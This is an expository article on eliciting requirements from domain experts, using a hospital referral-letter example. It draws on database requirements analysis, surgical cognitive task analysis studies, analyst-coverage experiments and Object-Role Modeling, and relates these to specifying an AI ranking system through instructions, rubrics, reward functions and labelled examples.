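# Eliciting the Specification of an AI System from Domain Experts: Lessons from Database Requirements Analysis

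## Why domain experts struggle to state what a database must hold

A database is an organised store of information that people and programs can search and update. Most business databases keep their contents in tables. A hospital clinic might have one table of patients and another of appointments, with a row for each patient or appointment and a column for each thing the clinic wants to know about it. The schema defines which tables exist, which columns they have, what sort of value each column accepts, and how the rows of one table connect to the rows of another. Each column holds one data element, a separately stored item of information such as a date of birth. When the schema has no column for a piece of information, staff end up typing it into a free-text notes box, where no program can reliably find it, or keeping it on paper.

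Deciding what the columns should be takes two kinds of knowledge, and usually two people: an analyst who knows how to design databases and a domain expert who knows the work the database must support. *Augmenting UML with Fact-orientation* (Halpin, 2001) notes that domain experts often have no skill in the notations designers use. Analysts, however good at design, may not know whether a patient can have two open referrals at once. *Systems Analysis and Database Requirements*, a chapter in a relational database textbook, says that designers cannot produce even an adequate design unless they understand what the data mean and how people use them. The content of the schema therefore has to come from the domain expert, who has probably never designed a schema.

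Getting requirements out of a domain expert is called elicitation. Zowghi and Coulin stress in their survey, *Requirements Elicitation*, that analysts discover requirements as well as collect them, and that some needs take shape only during the conversation. The analyst asks questions, records the answers, steers the discussion and mediates when experts disagree. In practice the work often stops when time or money runs out, whether or not the requirements are complete.

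### Tasks and data elements

Database designers find elicitation hard because domain experts are not used to thinking in discrete data elements. When people are asked about their work, they describe what they do, roughly in the order they do it. A database stores the information those actions leave behind, such as a date, a name or a decision. Someone has to translate the description into data elements, and experts have rarely had any reason to learn how.

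The observation is hard to trace to a single author, because database textbooks mostly imply it in their advice rather than state it. *Good Habits*, a chapter of the textbook *Mastering Data Modeling*, tells modellers to use the users' vocabulary and to ask first about data, not processing. The second rule would be unnecessary if experts volunteered the data. Teorey, Lightstone and colleagues (2011), in *Requirements Analysis and Conceptual Data Modeling*, note that designers often analyse the requirements and draw up the logical design at the same time, which is at least consistent with experts not arriving with a finished list of what the database must hold.

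The most explicit version comes from Terry Halpin, the computer scientist who formalised a design method called Object-Role Modeling. He criticised the common practice of gathering requirements through use cases, which are short accounts of how somebody uses a system to get something done. In *Fact-Orientation before Object-Orientation* (1999), he wrote that modellers who start from use cases usually reach their data model by "little more than a black art". Use cases centre on behaviour, so they give the modeller only part of what the data model needs. Halpin was arguing for a method of his own, and his evidence was professional experience rather than measurement. His account also leaves open whether the fault lies with the experts, who may describe tasks simply because the analyst asked about them.

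Other writers on requirements attribute the difficulty to a wider range of causes. In *Issues in Requirements Elicitation*, a report from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, Christel and Kang (1992) group ten known problems under scope, understanding and volatility. Seven of the ten concern understanding. Users have an incomplete grasp of their own needs and leave out what seems obvious to them, but analysts also know too little about the work, and the two sides speak different languages. Christel and Kang also repeat a figure from the Savant Institute that poor communication between user and analyst caused 56% of the errors in installed systems. The figure is second-hand and does not separate what users failed to say from what analysts misheard, so it supports little beyond the general claim that poor communication causes errors.

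In an invented example, a hospital clinic wants a database to keep track of referral letters, in which family doctors and other departments ask the clinic to see a patient. When the analyst asks the nurse who sorts the letters how she works, she describes tasks rather than data elements: "I read the letter, ring the doctor if something looks odd, and book the urgent ones first."

This describes her job well enough for a new colleague to start from, but the analyst needs to break it into parts. Aalto University's *Reading a Case Description*, part of a course on database design, teaches students to go through such a description three times: once for things and roles, once for actions, connections and rules, and once for the questions it leaves open. Reading the nurse's sentence this way gives something like the following.

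| The nurse's words | Data elements behind them | Still to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "I read the letter" | date of the letter, date of arrival, sender, patient | Can one letter concern two patients? |
| "ring the doctor if something looks odd" | date of the call, reason for it, outcome | Does she ring the sender or the clinic's own doctor? |
| "book the urgent ones first" | urgency, who set it, appointment date | Can anyone change the urgency later? |

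One sentence has produced ten data elements, and the nurse named perhaps two of them. The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. In the Aalto University course, a six-sentence description of a teaching platform leaves six open questions after the third reading, including whether a student may enrol once a course has begun. Students write these questions down instead of guessing the answers, because a guess can end up in a database table without anyone noticing that it was a guess.

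However, careful reading recovers only what the nurse's sentence touches on. Doctors sometimes withdraw a referral because the patient has recovered or moved away, and sometimes the same letter arrives twice, once electronically and once by post. The nurse deals with both situations but mentioned neither. If the schema has no place for a withdrawal, the clinic will keep offering appointments to people who no longer need them. The analyst needs a source other than her sentence for the question that would uncover this problem.

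### The clinic asks for an AI system

Suppose the clinic now also wants an AI system that reads the incoming letters and ranks them, most urgent first. Someone has to decide what counts as a good ranking, and the specification is whatever conveys that decision to the system. The schema was the database's specification, but an AI system's specification can take several forms, which developers often combine.

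The simplest form of specification is a set of written instructions. A language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, can take a page of instructions in ordinary prose, such as to put suspected cancers first and to flag letters with no patient number. These instructions are much like what the nurse would tell a new colleague, and they have the same gaps.

A rubric is more orderly. It is a weighted list of criteria, each a checkable statement about a good or bad output. For example, a ranking might get five points if every suspected cancer is in the top group, and lose three if it includes a letter that the sender has withdrawn. A person or another program can then mark the system's rankings against the list. But the rubric can only include the criterion about withdrawn letters if someone has thought of that case.

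Developers can also write a reward function, a rule that turns each output into a number, and train the system to produce outputs that earn higher numbers. The clinic might take 100 old letters that the nurse has put in order, which form 4,950 pairs, and use as the reward the share of pairs that the system puts in the same order as she did. This is a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for everything the clinic cares about. But the nurse threw out the duplicates before she sorted the letters, so no pair contains one, and a system that would book the same patient twice can still earn the highest reward.

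With labelled examples, nobody has to put a rule into words. The developers collect a few thousand past letters, each with the urgency that the nurse gave it, and train the system to predict her rating from the text. But she based some of those ratings partly on what the doctor told her by telephone, which is not in the letter. The system has to imitate those judgements without some of the information that went into them, and nothing in the examples marks which ratings these are.

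Database designers have decades of practice at getting requirements out of people like this nurse, and there are decent reasons to think the same practice works for specifying the behaviour of an AI system. The expert has the same habits of speech in both cases, so a question that uncovers withdrawn letters for a schema will also uncover them for a rubric. The developers may even need to ask less, since a language model has been trained on a lot of text about how hospitals work and might handle a duplicate sensibly without instructions.

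The words "looks odd" give grounds for doubt. For the database, the analyst needs a column where the nurse can record the reason for the call. The schema doesn't have to define what makes a letter odd, because the nurse still judges that herself. An AI system that ranks the letters has to make that judgement in her place, so its specification must somehow convey what makes a letter odd. The database method also depends on conditions that a stream of judgements may not meet, such as having familiar records that already contain what the expert needs. Neither side is obviously right, and the answer may well differ between steps of the method.

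### Why the expert left it out

How an analyst should handle an omission depends on why the expert left out the requirement, which the notes don't show. The literature on requirements offers at least five explanations, which overlap. The best clue to which one applies is what the expert says when the analyst asks about the missing requirement.

The nurse probably forgot withdrawn letters because they turn up only a few times a month and she was thinking of an ordinary morning. If the analyst asks whether a doctor ever takes a referral back, she will say yes at once and explain what she does. She needed a cue to recall what she knew, and loosely run interviews supply cues haphazardly. Zowghi and Coulin warn that conversations without a set agenda may neglect some topics completely, and they consider questionnaires useful mainly as checklists to make sure the fundamentals come up early. Researchers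 have measured how much experts leave out until someone prompts them.

The nurse may have left out duplicates for a different reason. She bins them every day and could hardly have forgotten them, but it did not occur to her that anyone would need telling. Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues (2013), in *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, point out that people communicate efficiently by not spelling out what they share, and that confusion starts when one of them does not in fact share it. People are most likely to take for granted the things they do constantly. Product designers face a similar problem with customers. SOPHIST's *Eliciting Requirements*, a chapter of a handbook on requirements engineering, uses Noriaki Kano's 1978 model, in which a product's "basic features" are the ones customers take for granted. An analyst who asks the nurse what matters most to her will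 therefore tend to miss what she takes for granted.

An expert may also know the answer but lack words for it that the analyst shares. Designers speak of cardinality (how many rows of one kind may go with a row of another) and optionality (whether there has to be one at all). *Data Modeling*, a Modern Analyst article for business analysts, remarks that very few business people could state their own rules in those terms. The nurse would not understand a question about the cardinality between letters and patients, though she knows that a letter about twins concerns two patients. Shared words can cause more trouble than unfamiliar ones. By "urgent" the nurse may mean "within two weeks", and treat "today" as a separate category that she never puts in the pile, while the analyst takes "urgent" to be a checkbox. Zowghi and Coulin observe that a concept can be clear to one community and opaque to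 another, and that this often goes unnoticed unless someone looks for it.

It is harder to find out what makes a letter look odd. The nurse can pick such letters out and may give a reason or two if pressed, but she may be unable to say what she is responding to. *Unknown knowns* (Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh, 2011) is named after the category missing from Donald Rumsfeld's list of known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. In requirements work, an unknown known is knowledge that a customer holds and the analyst does not receive. Duplicates fit this definition too, but a good question gets the nurse to mention them, whereas no question may get her to explain oddness. Philosophers and psychologists have built theories of tacit knowledge on this limit. It hardly matters for the database, but working out what makes a letter odd could be most of the job of specifying the ranking system.

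Sometimes there is nothing to elicit yet because nobody has decided. The nurse and the consultant may disagree about whether a patient who has waited ten weeks with a moderate complaint should go ahead of a new patient whose complaint is slightly worse, or they may never have thought about it. Christel and Kang note that users' needs mature as they learn more during development, and Zowghi and Coulin add that elicitation can itself cause requirements to change. An expert who answers confidently may therefore have only just made up her mind, and may change it again on seeing the result. A database can accommodate much of this indecision, because it stores waiting time and urgency in separate columns and leaves the choice to whoever books the appointment. A ranking has to put one of the two patients first, so if the clinic has not decided, the developers must, or the order will depend on whatever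 pattern the old letters contain.

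## How much experts leave out, and which questions recover it

To measure how much the nurse leaves out, an analyst would need a complete list of what she does, but a clinic with such a list would have little need to interview her. Researchers in surgical teaching built their list from other experts instead. They chose the cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation short enough to write down in full, in which a surgeon opens an airway through a membrane at the front of the neck.

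### Surgeons teaching an emergency operation

For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers at the University of Southern California filmed three expert surgeons teaching the operation, then interviewed each of them about it. Three more surgeons helped build a reference list of 46 steps, which included things a surgeon has to know, actions and a few decisions. The researchers compared transcripts of the teaching with this list.

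| Kind of step | On the list | Left out while teaching (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

Taken together, the surgeons left out about 60% of the list. They did best on actions, but they explained how to carry out an action only 13% of the time. They mentioned decisions least, even though decisions matter most for the ranking system, which has to decide in the nurse's place.

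In each interview, the surgeon first described the operation unaided (free recall) and then answered the interviewer's targeted questions (prompted recall). On average, the surgeons gave 44% of the steps (about 20) in free recall and 66% (about 31) once prompted, so the questions recovered 11 of the 26 missing steps. The free-recall figure is close to the roughly 40% of steps they mentioned while teaching, so the classroom was probably not what made them leave steps out.

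A study of three surgeons describing one operation cannot establish what share of their knowledge experts in general leave out. The 73% figure for decisions rests on five steps and three people, or 15 chances to mention something, so a single talkative surgeon could have changed it a lot. The study can undercount omissions because its list includes only steps that at least one surgeon put into words, so a step they all overlooked is not counted. It can also overcount them because the researchers worked from transcripts, which miss anything a surgeon silently shows a student, such as how to hold the retractor. Prompting always came second, and no comparison group got a second unprompted try, so some of the 11 recovered steps may be due to extra time. The study does show that competent people who are trying to be complete can miss more than half of a short procedure, and that questions recover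 a good part of what they missed.

One trial gives partial evidence on whether the missing steps matter. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons to the usual course on the same operation or to a course built from interviews with six surgeons. On a practice model, the interview-based group averaged 17.75 points out of 19 and the usual-course group 15.14. But the marking checklist came from the same interviews, the groups had different instructors, and only the interview-based group had a printed aid to practise with. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, note a similar problem in earlier trials, which changed the source of the content and the design of the teaching at the same time. Campbell's trial shows that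 trainees can use what the interviews recovered, but not how much of the 2.6-point difference comes from the recovered steps.

### Automatised skill

The researchers attribute the omissions to automatisation. A beginner attends to every step, but after years of repetition an expert performs the steps without attention and, on this account, loses conscious access to them. That would explain why experts were so bad at reporting decisions, since an experienced surgeon may see where to cut without any sense of having chosen.

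The explanation fits this operation less well than it might because, as Campbell and colleagues note, even expert surgeons do not perform it very often. Years of practice could have automatised its components, such as making an incision or finding a structure by touch, but hardly the whole sequence. The 11 steps that surgeons supplied under questioning cannot have been inaccessible to them. Ordinary reasons for omitting those steps, such as forgetting without a cue or thinking something too obvious to say, would produce the same numbers. This does not settle whether the 15 steps that stayed missing are tacit.

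The surgeons' interviewers used cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation methods. Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, traces the phrase to the late 1970s. Machines were taking over repetitive physical work, and older task analysis, which recorded visible behaviour, revealed little about the thinking still left to people. A later review counted more than 100 variants of cognitive task analysis.

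In the version Campbell and colleagues describe, the interviewer asks for the goal of the operation, the equipment, the reasons for and against operating, and the main steps. For each decision, the interviewer also asks under what conditions the surgeon would choose each alternative. Each surgeon then corrects a written account of the interview, and all six review the merged account. The question about alternatives probably brings out the decisions, since "make the incision" does not sound like a decision until somebody asks when you would make it differently.

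### Questioning an expert about a real incident

The best-established variant is the critical decision method. The interviewer asks the expert to recall one challenging incident and spends up to two hours on it, finding out what the expert noticed, what she took it to mean and what she did. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, gives a template for a shorter form, the Recent Case Walkthrough, which shows how the questioning proceeds:

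1. The expert tells the story of her most recent problem, including when it happened, what she had to achieve and what she did.
2. The interviewer turns the story into a timeline, with a row for each event.
3. The expert corrects the timeline and adds to it.
4. The two go through it again row by row, and the interviewer asks at each judgement what information she needed, where she got it, what she did with it and how the case compared with typical ones.

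Suppose the analyst asks the clinic's nurse about the last letter that looked odd. She says it came on Tuesday and she rang the family doctor. On the second pass, she adds that she looked the patient up before ringing. On the third, the analyst asks what she was looking for. She explains that the letter asked for a routine appointment but mentioned that the patient had lost ten kilos since the spring, and she wanted to see whether an earlier letter had said the same. The analyst now has a data element (earlier referrals for the same patient) and part of what "odd" means (the stated urgency doesn't match the symptoms). The nurse would probably have offered neither if asked to define an odd letter.

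The evidence that such interviews yield sound information is fairly good but indirect. Militello cites a study in which experts gave the same accounts of incidents three and five months after the first interview. Their accounts were stable, but people can also repeat a mistaken memory consistently. In other work, independent nurses judged the findings from interviews with their colleagues to be accurate, and some of those findings were not in the existing training materials. This is encouraging, but recognising correct items is easier than noticing missing ones, so the nurses' approval is only weak evidence that the findings were complete.

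A related set of questions, the Knowledge Audit, asks for many short examples instead of one long incident. Hoffman's version includes questions about times when the expert noticed something wrong, improvised, or trusted her own judgement over the equipment. The last of these can uncover unwritten rules. In one of Hoffman's projects, a weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by counting how many floors of the city-centre buildings she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. Hoffman observes that nobody would allow such a rule into a formal procedure, and that many unwritten rules depart from what experts are supposed to do. An expert may therefore keep quiet about such a rule even if she remembers it.

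These methods have two drawbacks for the clinic. First, interviews about challenging incidents tend to miss routine cases. The nurse bins duplicate letters every day without difficulty, so she is unlikely to choose one for her story, and a ranking system specified from her hardest cases could fail on easy ones. Second, the interviewing takes skill. *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews*, a study of expert interviewers, starts from the observation that knowing how to run such an interview is itself largely implicit.

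Militello led a project for the US Navy to make the methods easier to learn. In the simplified version, the expert first spends about 20 minutes breaking the job into three to six steps and marking the ones that need hard thinking. The interviewer can also supply a simulated incident, so nobody has to find a suitable real one. After a six-hour workshop, 23 graduate students used the methods to interview firefighters or naval technicians, and expert raters judged the material the students collected relevant and accurate. The ratings covered only that material, so they don't measure how much the students missed.

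### What analysts fail to find

Analysts also leave out requirements, even when the client has a checklist of the whole domain. *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, 2024) combines 14 quasi-experiments, which are experiments without full random assignment. In these, 134 people, mostly master's students, played the analyst in 148 sessions. In 124 of the sessions, the analyst held an unscripted interview with a client, usually for 30 minutes, and then had up to 90 minutes to write a report. Three people took turns as the client, with training and a checklist to keep their answers consistent. The researchers marked which elements of the domain appeared in each report.

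The analysts were unfamiliar with one domain, a battery-recycling plant with 51 elements, but knew the other, a messaging application with 54. In the recycling domain, which 88 analysts investigated by interview, some elements were found by almost every analyst and others by almost none.

| Element of the recycling domain | Analysts who reported it |
|---|---|
| Battery | 97% |
| Machine | 95% |
| Separating the batteries | 92% |
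| Delivery note | 53% |
| Entering the delivery note | 27% |
| Collection note | 25% |
| Incinerator | 6% |
| Entering the collection note | 1% |

The analysts described how the batteries moved through the machines but mostly missed the paperwork at either end. A database designer needs the paperwork more than the machine steps, because the database would store delivery notes, batches and collection notes. The messaging reports had a similar gap. Of the 36 analysts, 64% recorded that users log in with a name and password, but only 17% recorded what should happen when the password is wrong.

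Elements with high hit rates clustered around a few central ones, which were the battery and the machine in one domain and the user and the message in the other. Aranda and colleagues offer the working hypothesis that analysts start from whatever is most important, move to its neighbours and rarely jump to a distant part of the domain. This would explain why half an hour of sensible conversation about the clinic's referral letters might never get to withdrawals, which happen after the letter has been read, ranked and filed.

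Experience made no visible difference. In the recycling domain, 33 novices with at most a year of requirements work, 23 people with two to four years and 17 with five or more found and missed much the same elements. The most experienced group was small, and a single short interview in an unfamiliar domain gives experienced analysts little chance to show their skill. Still, a clinic that hires a senior analyst has no reason to assume that experience alone will be enough to uncover the collection note.

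### What analysts hear and do not write down

A low hit rate can mean that the analyst never asked, or that she heard the answer and left it out of the report. To tell these apart, Aranda and colleagues replaced the client with a recording of just under seven minutes that mentioned every element. Listeners had 20 minutes and could replay any part. They wrote a report, then filled in a questionnaire about the domain. Fourteen people did this for the recycling domain and ten for messaging.

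| Domain | Report after an interview | Report after the recording | Questionnaire after the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 42% | 56% | 67% |
| Messaging | 35% | 35% | 71% |

The figures are average shares of all the elements in the domain. In messaging, hearing a complete description did not improve the listeners' written reports, yet the same listeners supplied twice as many elements when answering a questionnaire. Aranda and colleagues conclude that the losses occur in the written report rather than in the conversation. Their recycling figures only partly support this. A complete description raised the reports by 14 percentage points and the questionnaire added another 11, so unasked questions and unwritten answers seem to have caused similar losses.

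The messaging result also has a weakness, because most people know how a chat application works and could have answered some of the questionnaire from general knowledge rather than from the recording. The ten listeners wrote very short reports, too, which makes the increase to 71% look bigger than it might have otherwise. The gain was much smaller in the unfamiliar domain, where guessing is harder.

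Even the smaller gain is worth having, because it takes so little effort. Like the surgeons, the analyst in these experiments knew more than she produced unaided. An analyst can prompt herself by writing up her notes under a list of headings (who sends the letter, what can go wrong with it, what happens afterwards). If she instead gives the developers of a ranking system a page of free prose, they can't tell whether a missing case is one the nurse never mentioned or one the analyst forgot to write down.

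### Why questions about tasks beat abstract ones

If experts and analysts both depend on cues, the wording of the questions should affect what information they elicit. Aranda and colleagues review several experiments on this. The comparisons between kinds of question mostly agree in direction, but the review doesn't report the size of the differences.

Browne and Rogich (2001) asked 45 workers who had experience with computers and databases to work out the requirements for an online grocery shop. They compared three sets of questions that an analyst could use without knowing anything about groceries. The most abstract set, which asked things like who uses the system and what kinds of things users do, produced the fewest requirements, and a set built around the characteristics of the task produced the most.

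Pitts and Browne (2007) gave a similar grocery problem to 54 practising analysts with at least two years' experience. Each analyst first held an unscripted interview. In a second session, some used general questions and others used procedural prompts, which are specific questions designed to get around known weaknesses of memory and judgement. The analysts who used procedural prompts gathered more requirements and a more complete set.

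Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012), in *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, list some of these weaknesses. People recall recent and vivid events more easily than ordinary ones. They judge a new situation by an old one without adjusting enough, and they look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Remedies in the literature the paper reviews include taking the expert through events in reverse order or asking her to describe them from somebody else's position.

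To answer "What kinds of things do users do?", the nurse has to survey her whole job and sort it into kinds. That is the analyst's work, and she has had no training in it, so she will name two or three things from an ordinary morning and stop. When asked "What was waiting for you when you came back from leave?", she only has to describe a particular pile of letters, some of them duplicates and one or two from doctors asking what happened to the first letter.

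These findings about how to get material out of the expert are compatible with Halpin's objection to starting a data model from descriptions of use, which concerns what the analyst does with the material afterwards. An analyst can ask about Tuesday's letter in the nurse's terms and later work out the columns, or the criteria for the ranking, herself.

Task questions may not widen the range of requirements that experts give. In Browne and Rogich's experiment, the better questions produced more requirements but did not significantly increase the number of categories covered. The extra requirements may have come largely from parts of the problem that the conversation would have reached anyway. Pitts and Browne found greater completeness, counting both the range of categories and the number of requirements in each, so the evidence on range is mixed.

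An analyst may need an outline of the subject to reach neglected areas. Agarwal and Tanniru (1990) tested one with 20 graduate students and 10 experienced practitioners, who had to elicit the rules and criteria behind decisions on capital budgets. Some held unstructured interviews, and others followed a structure derived from a general model of business decisions. The structured interviews yielded more rules and more criteria, and students with the structure even outperformed practitioners without it. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to specifying an AI system, because its interviews covered how experts decide rather than what a system should store. The benefit of structure also fits Pitts and Browne's earlier finding that analysts who stopped asking once they had covered a list of topics they had in mind beforehand did better than those who used other stopping rules.

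Hadar and colleagues report that prompts written for a particular domain are usually stronger still, but only someone who knows the domain can write them. Analysts who know a field may also infer a requirement instead of asking about it. Daniel Berry, whom they cite, recommends including a "smart ignoramus" on the team, who has no assumptions and so notices when something is left unsaid. A former nurse could write good questions about referral letters for the clinic but might fail to ask what "urgent" means because she thinks she knows.

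Changing the elicitation technique seems to help less reliably than improving the questions. In *Development of a methodology for optimizing the elicited knowledge*, Chao ran an experiment with 24 people that compared interviews with thinking aloud, deriving rules from examples, and rating cases against one another. For debugging, interviews and deriving rules from examples produced better knowledge than the other two techniques. For diagnosis and interpretation, the technique made no significant difference. Sorting referral letters is closer to interpretation than to debugging, so the clinic might do better to improve the analyst's questions than to replace the interview.

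### How many experts to ask

A second expert helps to the extent that she leaves out different things from the first. Aranda and colleagues make the same point about analysts, noting that two who each find 40% of a domain might together have 80% of it, or still only 40%. For the three surgeons in free recall, three accounts at 44% would together cover about 82% of the steps if each surgeon's omissions were independent of the others', but only 44% if all three left out the same steps. The average alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart, and Campbell and colleagues, who merged six surgeons' accounts, do not report how much each one added.

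The recycling interviews allow a better estimate of how many elements a team of analysts would find. If a share *p* of analysts reports an element, the chance that *n* randomly chosen analysts all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging this chance over the 51 elements and subtracting the result from 1 gives the team's expected coverage, which we can compare with the coverage it would reach if every element were equally easy to find.

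| Number of analysts | Coverage if all elements were equally easy | Coverage at the actual hit rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 66% | 58% |
| 3 | 80% | 67% |
| 6 | 96% | 80% |

The second analyst adds 17 points and the third adds 9. After six interviews, a fifth of the domain is still missing. Most of the missing elements are ones that hardly anyone finds by talking freely, such as the incinerator and the entry of the collection note. More people asking in the same way would recover these very slowly, whereas a single question about what happens to the waste could recover several at once.

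The calculation is about analysts, and experts may behave differently. They do different jobs and see different things, which should make their omissions overlap less. But experts with the same training are likely to take the same things for granted, and then the curve could be flatter than the one in the table. The individual matters as well. In Chao's experiment, the expert's cognitive abilities significantly affected how much knowledge the interviewer obtained. Among the recycling interviews, the plant's suppliers appeared in 40% of the reports when one client answered and in all 12 when another did, although both worked from the same checklist. (The second client spoke Spanish, his first language, and the first spoke English, which was foreign to him, so it may have been fluency and not knowledge that made the difference.)

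A project's budget usually determines how many experts it can interview. A two-hour interview takes time to prepare and longer to analyse, and Militello, Salwei and colleagues, in *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, note that researchers have traditionally applied these methods to small samples. They adapted the methods for 102 anaesthetists working through simulated emergencies, but a clinic sorting referral letters will not have that kind of budget. If it has time to interview only two or three people, it should choose ones whose work differs. A second nurse who sorts the same letters will probably forget withdrawals too, so the clinic should include the clerk who rings patients to offer appointments, who will remember them because she hears from patients who have already recovered.

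## Turning sample records into elementary facts

Even with better questions and a well-chosen second expert, interviews give the analyst only what people recall. Records can include details that people forget to mention. The clinic nurse's log of referral letters has a column for the sender, even if she doesn't think to mention senders in an interview.

Halpin's method, Object-Role Modeling, starts from such records. Its name comes from treating the world as objects that play roles in relationships, so that in "Ann employs Bob" Ann plays the role of employer and Bob that of employee. Montali, in *Data and Process Modelling*, a set of university lectures, lists seven steps in the design procedure. In plain words, the analyst has to:

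1. turn familiar examples into elementary facts;
2. work out the general types of fact and check them against sample data;
3. look for kinds of things to merge, and for values to calculate instead of storing;
4. add uniqueness rules, and check that each type of fact has the right number of parts;
5. add rules about what must be present, and look for facts that follow from others;
6. add rules about permitted values, about subtypes, and about how the contents of two types of fact compare;
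7. add any remaining rules and make final checks.

Montali calls the first step the most critical, because an analyst who gets it wrong has not understood the work.

### From a form to elementary facts

The analyst first collects reports, input forms and screens the expert already uses. Halpin, in *Fact-Orientation before Object-Orientation (Part 1)*, calls these samples data use cases. The expert then reads a record aloud in her own words. Montali recommends the "telephone heuristic", in which she imagines reading it to somebody who cannot see the page. A bare "20, Monday, VMC" would mean nothing over the telephone, so she has to state the connections that the form's layout only implies.

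In one of Halpin's examples, the expert reads out the top row of a room-booking report: room 20, at 9 a.m. on Monday, is for the activity VMC, which has the name "VisioModeler class". The analyst rewrites this as two sentences:

- Activity VMC takes place in room 20 at 9 a.m. on Monday.
- Activity VMC has the name "VisioModeler class".

An activity has the same name whichever room it takes place in. If the database stored the name with every booking, staff would have to correct a misspelled name in every row for that activity.

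Each of the two sentences is an elementary fact. It asserts that a particular thing has a property, or that particular things are related, and splitting it into smaller facts would lose information. "Ann smokes" and "Ann employs Bob" are elementary facts, but "Ann employs Bob and John" combines two. "Ann and Bob open a loan request" could mean one joint request or two separate ones, so the analyst has to ask which.

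Whether a sentence can be split into smaller facts can depend on how the organisation works. Montali gives the example "Tutorial group A meets at 3 p.m. on Monday in room CS-718". If every group meets once a week, the analyst can split this into a fact about the time and a fact about the room. But if group A also meets at 4 p.m. on Tuesday in room CS-513, splitting would leave two times and two rooms, with nothing to connect Monday to CS-718. The Monday row is the same in both cases, so only someone who knows the timetable can tell the analyst whether the group meets more than once a week.

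The rewriting also forces the analyst to decide how to identify each thing. Montali's sample has two students named "Bloggs FB", with different student numbers, so a name alone doesn't identify the student a fact is about.

Once the expert agrees with the sentences, the analyst replaces each particular thing with its kind. "Activity VMC takes place in room 20 at 9 a.m. on Monday" becomes "Activity takes place in Room at Time". The general sentence is a fact type, and the schema consists of fact types and the rules that restrict them.

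### Finding the rules in a film report

In *Fact-orientation before Object-orientation (Part 2)*, Halpin shows how to search for rules, using the example of a report that a film database has to produce. The report gives each person's country of birth as well as the details below.

| No. | Title | Director | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Backdraft | Ron Howard | Fred Bloggs, Ann Green |
| 2 | Crocodile Dundee | Peter Faiman | Ann Green, Ima Viewer, Tom Sawme |
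| 3 | Star Peace | Ann Green | none given |

Reading the rows aloud gives four fact types: a film has a title, a person directed a film, a person reviewed a film, and a person has a country of birth. The analyst still has to find out which combinations of facts the database should reject.

Uniqueness rules limit how many times something can take part in a relationship. An analyst who took the three rows at face value would write down four of them for titles and directors:

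- Each film has at most one title.
- Each film has at most one director.
- Each title belongs to at most one film.
- Each person directed at most one film.

The rules allowing only one film per title and one film per director hold only because the table is short. A database that enforced them would reject a second film by Ron Howard.

The analyst exposes the mistake with a counterexample check, inventing a row that breaks the supposed rules and asking the expert whether it could occur. Halpin adds a film 4 with the same title and director as film 3. The expert agrees that this is possible, so the analyst drops both rules and keeps the invented row in the documentation as an illustration.

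In logic, with D(p, f) for "person p directed film f", the false rule about directors is:

∀p ∀f ∀g: D(p, f) ∧ D(p, g) → f = g

In words, each person directed at most one film. Examples of directors with one film each can't prove this, however many there are, but a single person who directed two films would refute it. Asking the expert about an invented row is therefore more useful than collecting more sample rows.

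Mandatory rules concern what must be present. Film 3 has no reviewer, so the table itself shows that a film can do without one. All three films have a director, which could again be chance, but here the expert confirms the rule that every film must have one:

∀f ∃p: D(p, f)

Everyone in the table has also either directed or reviewed a film. Halpin would make that a rule too if the sample were significant, meaning that it showed all the patterns that matter, but the analyst can't tell from the sample whether it does.

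The last rule connects two fact types and is the easiest to overlook. Directing and reviewing both relate a person to a film. Whenever two fact types relate the same kinds of things, the analyst has to compare their contents. Ann Green directed one film and reviewed two others, so directors can evidently be reviewers. But no one in the table reviewed a film that they had directed themselves. The analyst therefore invents a row in which Ron Howard reviews *Backdraft*. This time the expert says that it could not happen, and the analyst adds an exclusion rule, with R(p, f) for "person p reviewed film f":

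¬∃p ∃f: D(p, f) ∧ R(p, f)

No person both directed and reviewed the same film. The expert had never stated this rule, perhaps because it seemed too obvious. The analyst found it by comparing two columns of names, which required no knowledge of the film business. Halpin made up both the report and the expert's answers, so the example shows how the check works but not how often it succeeds.

Common sense can't replace the expert's answer. In the room-booking report, Halpin invents a row that puts the same class in rooms 20 and 33 at 9 a.m. on Monday, and asks whether this could happen. Some organisations run a class across two rooms and others never would, so the expert has to say whether a class is limited to one room at a time.

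### The same check on the referral log

Suppose the clinic's log has these entries.

| Letter | Patient | Sender | Date of letter | Urgency | See within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Novak | Dr Malik | 3 March | urgent | 2 weeks |
| 102 | Reyes | Dr Owen | 3 March | routine | 12 weeks |
| 103 | Lind | Dr Malik | 4 March | urgent | 2 weeks |
| 104 | Okafor | Dr Shah | 5 March | routine | 12 weeks |

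Both urgent letters have a target of two weeks and both routine ones a target of twelve. If this is a rule and not a coincidence, it is a functional dependency. A column (or group of columns) X functionally determines a column Y when any two rows that agree on X must also agree on Y. For all rows r and s:

r[X] = s[X] → r[Y] = s[Y]

The rule that each film has at most one director has the same form, with the film determining the director.

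In this log the sender also appears to determine the urgency, since both of Dr Malik's letters are urgent and the other doctors sent one each. When the analyst asks about both patterns, the nurse says that an urgent letter could not have a target of six weeks, because the hospital sets the targets, but that Dr Malik could certainly send a routine letter. The analyst now stores the target once for each level of urgency, so that staff can change it in one place, and leaves urgency to be recorded for each letter.

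Halpin asks the same sort of question about a table of sports rankings, where first place always earns ten points. He acknowledges that the expert may answer wrongly, and relies on the later check of the number of parts in each fact type to catch the error.

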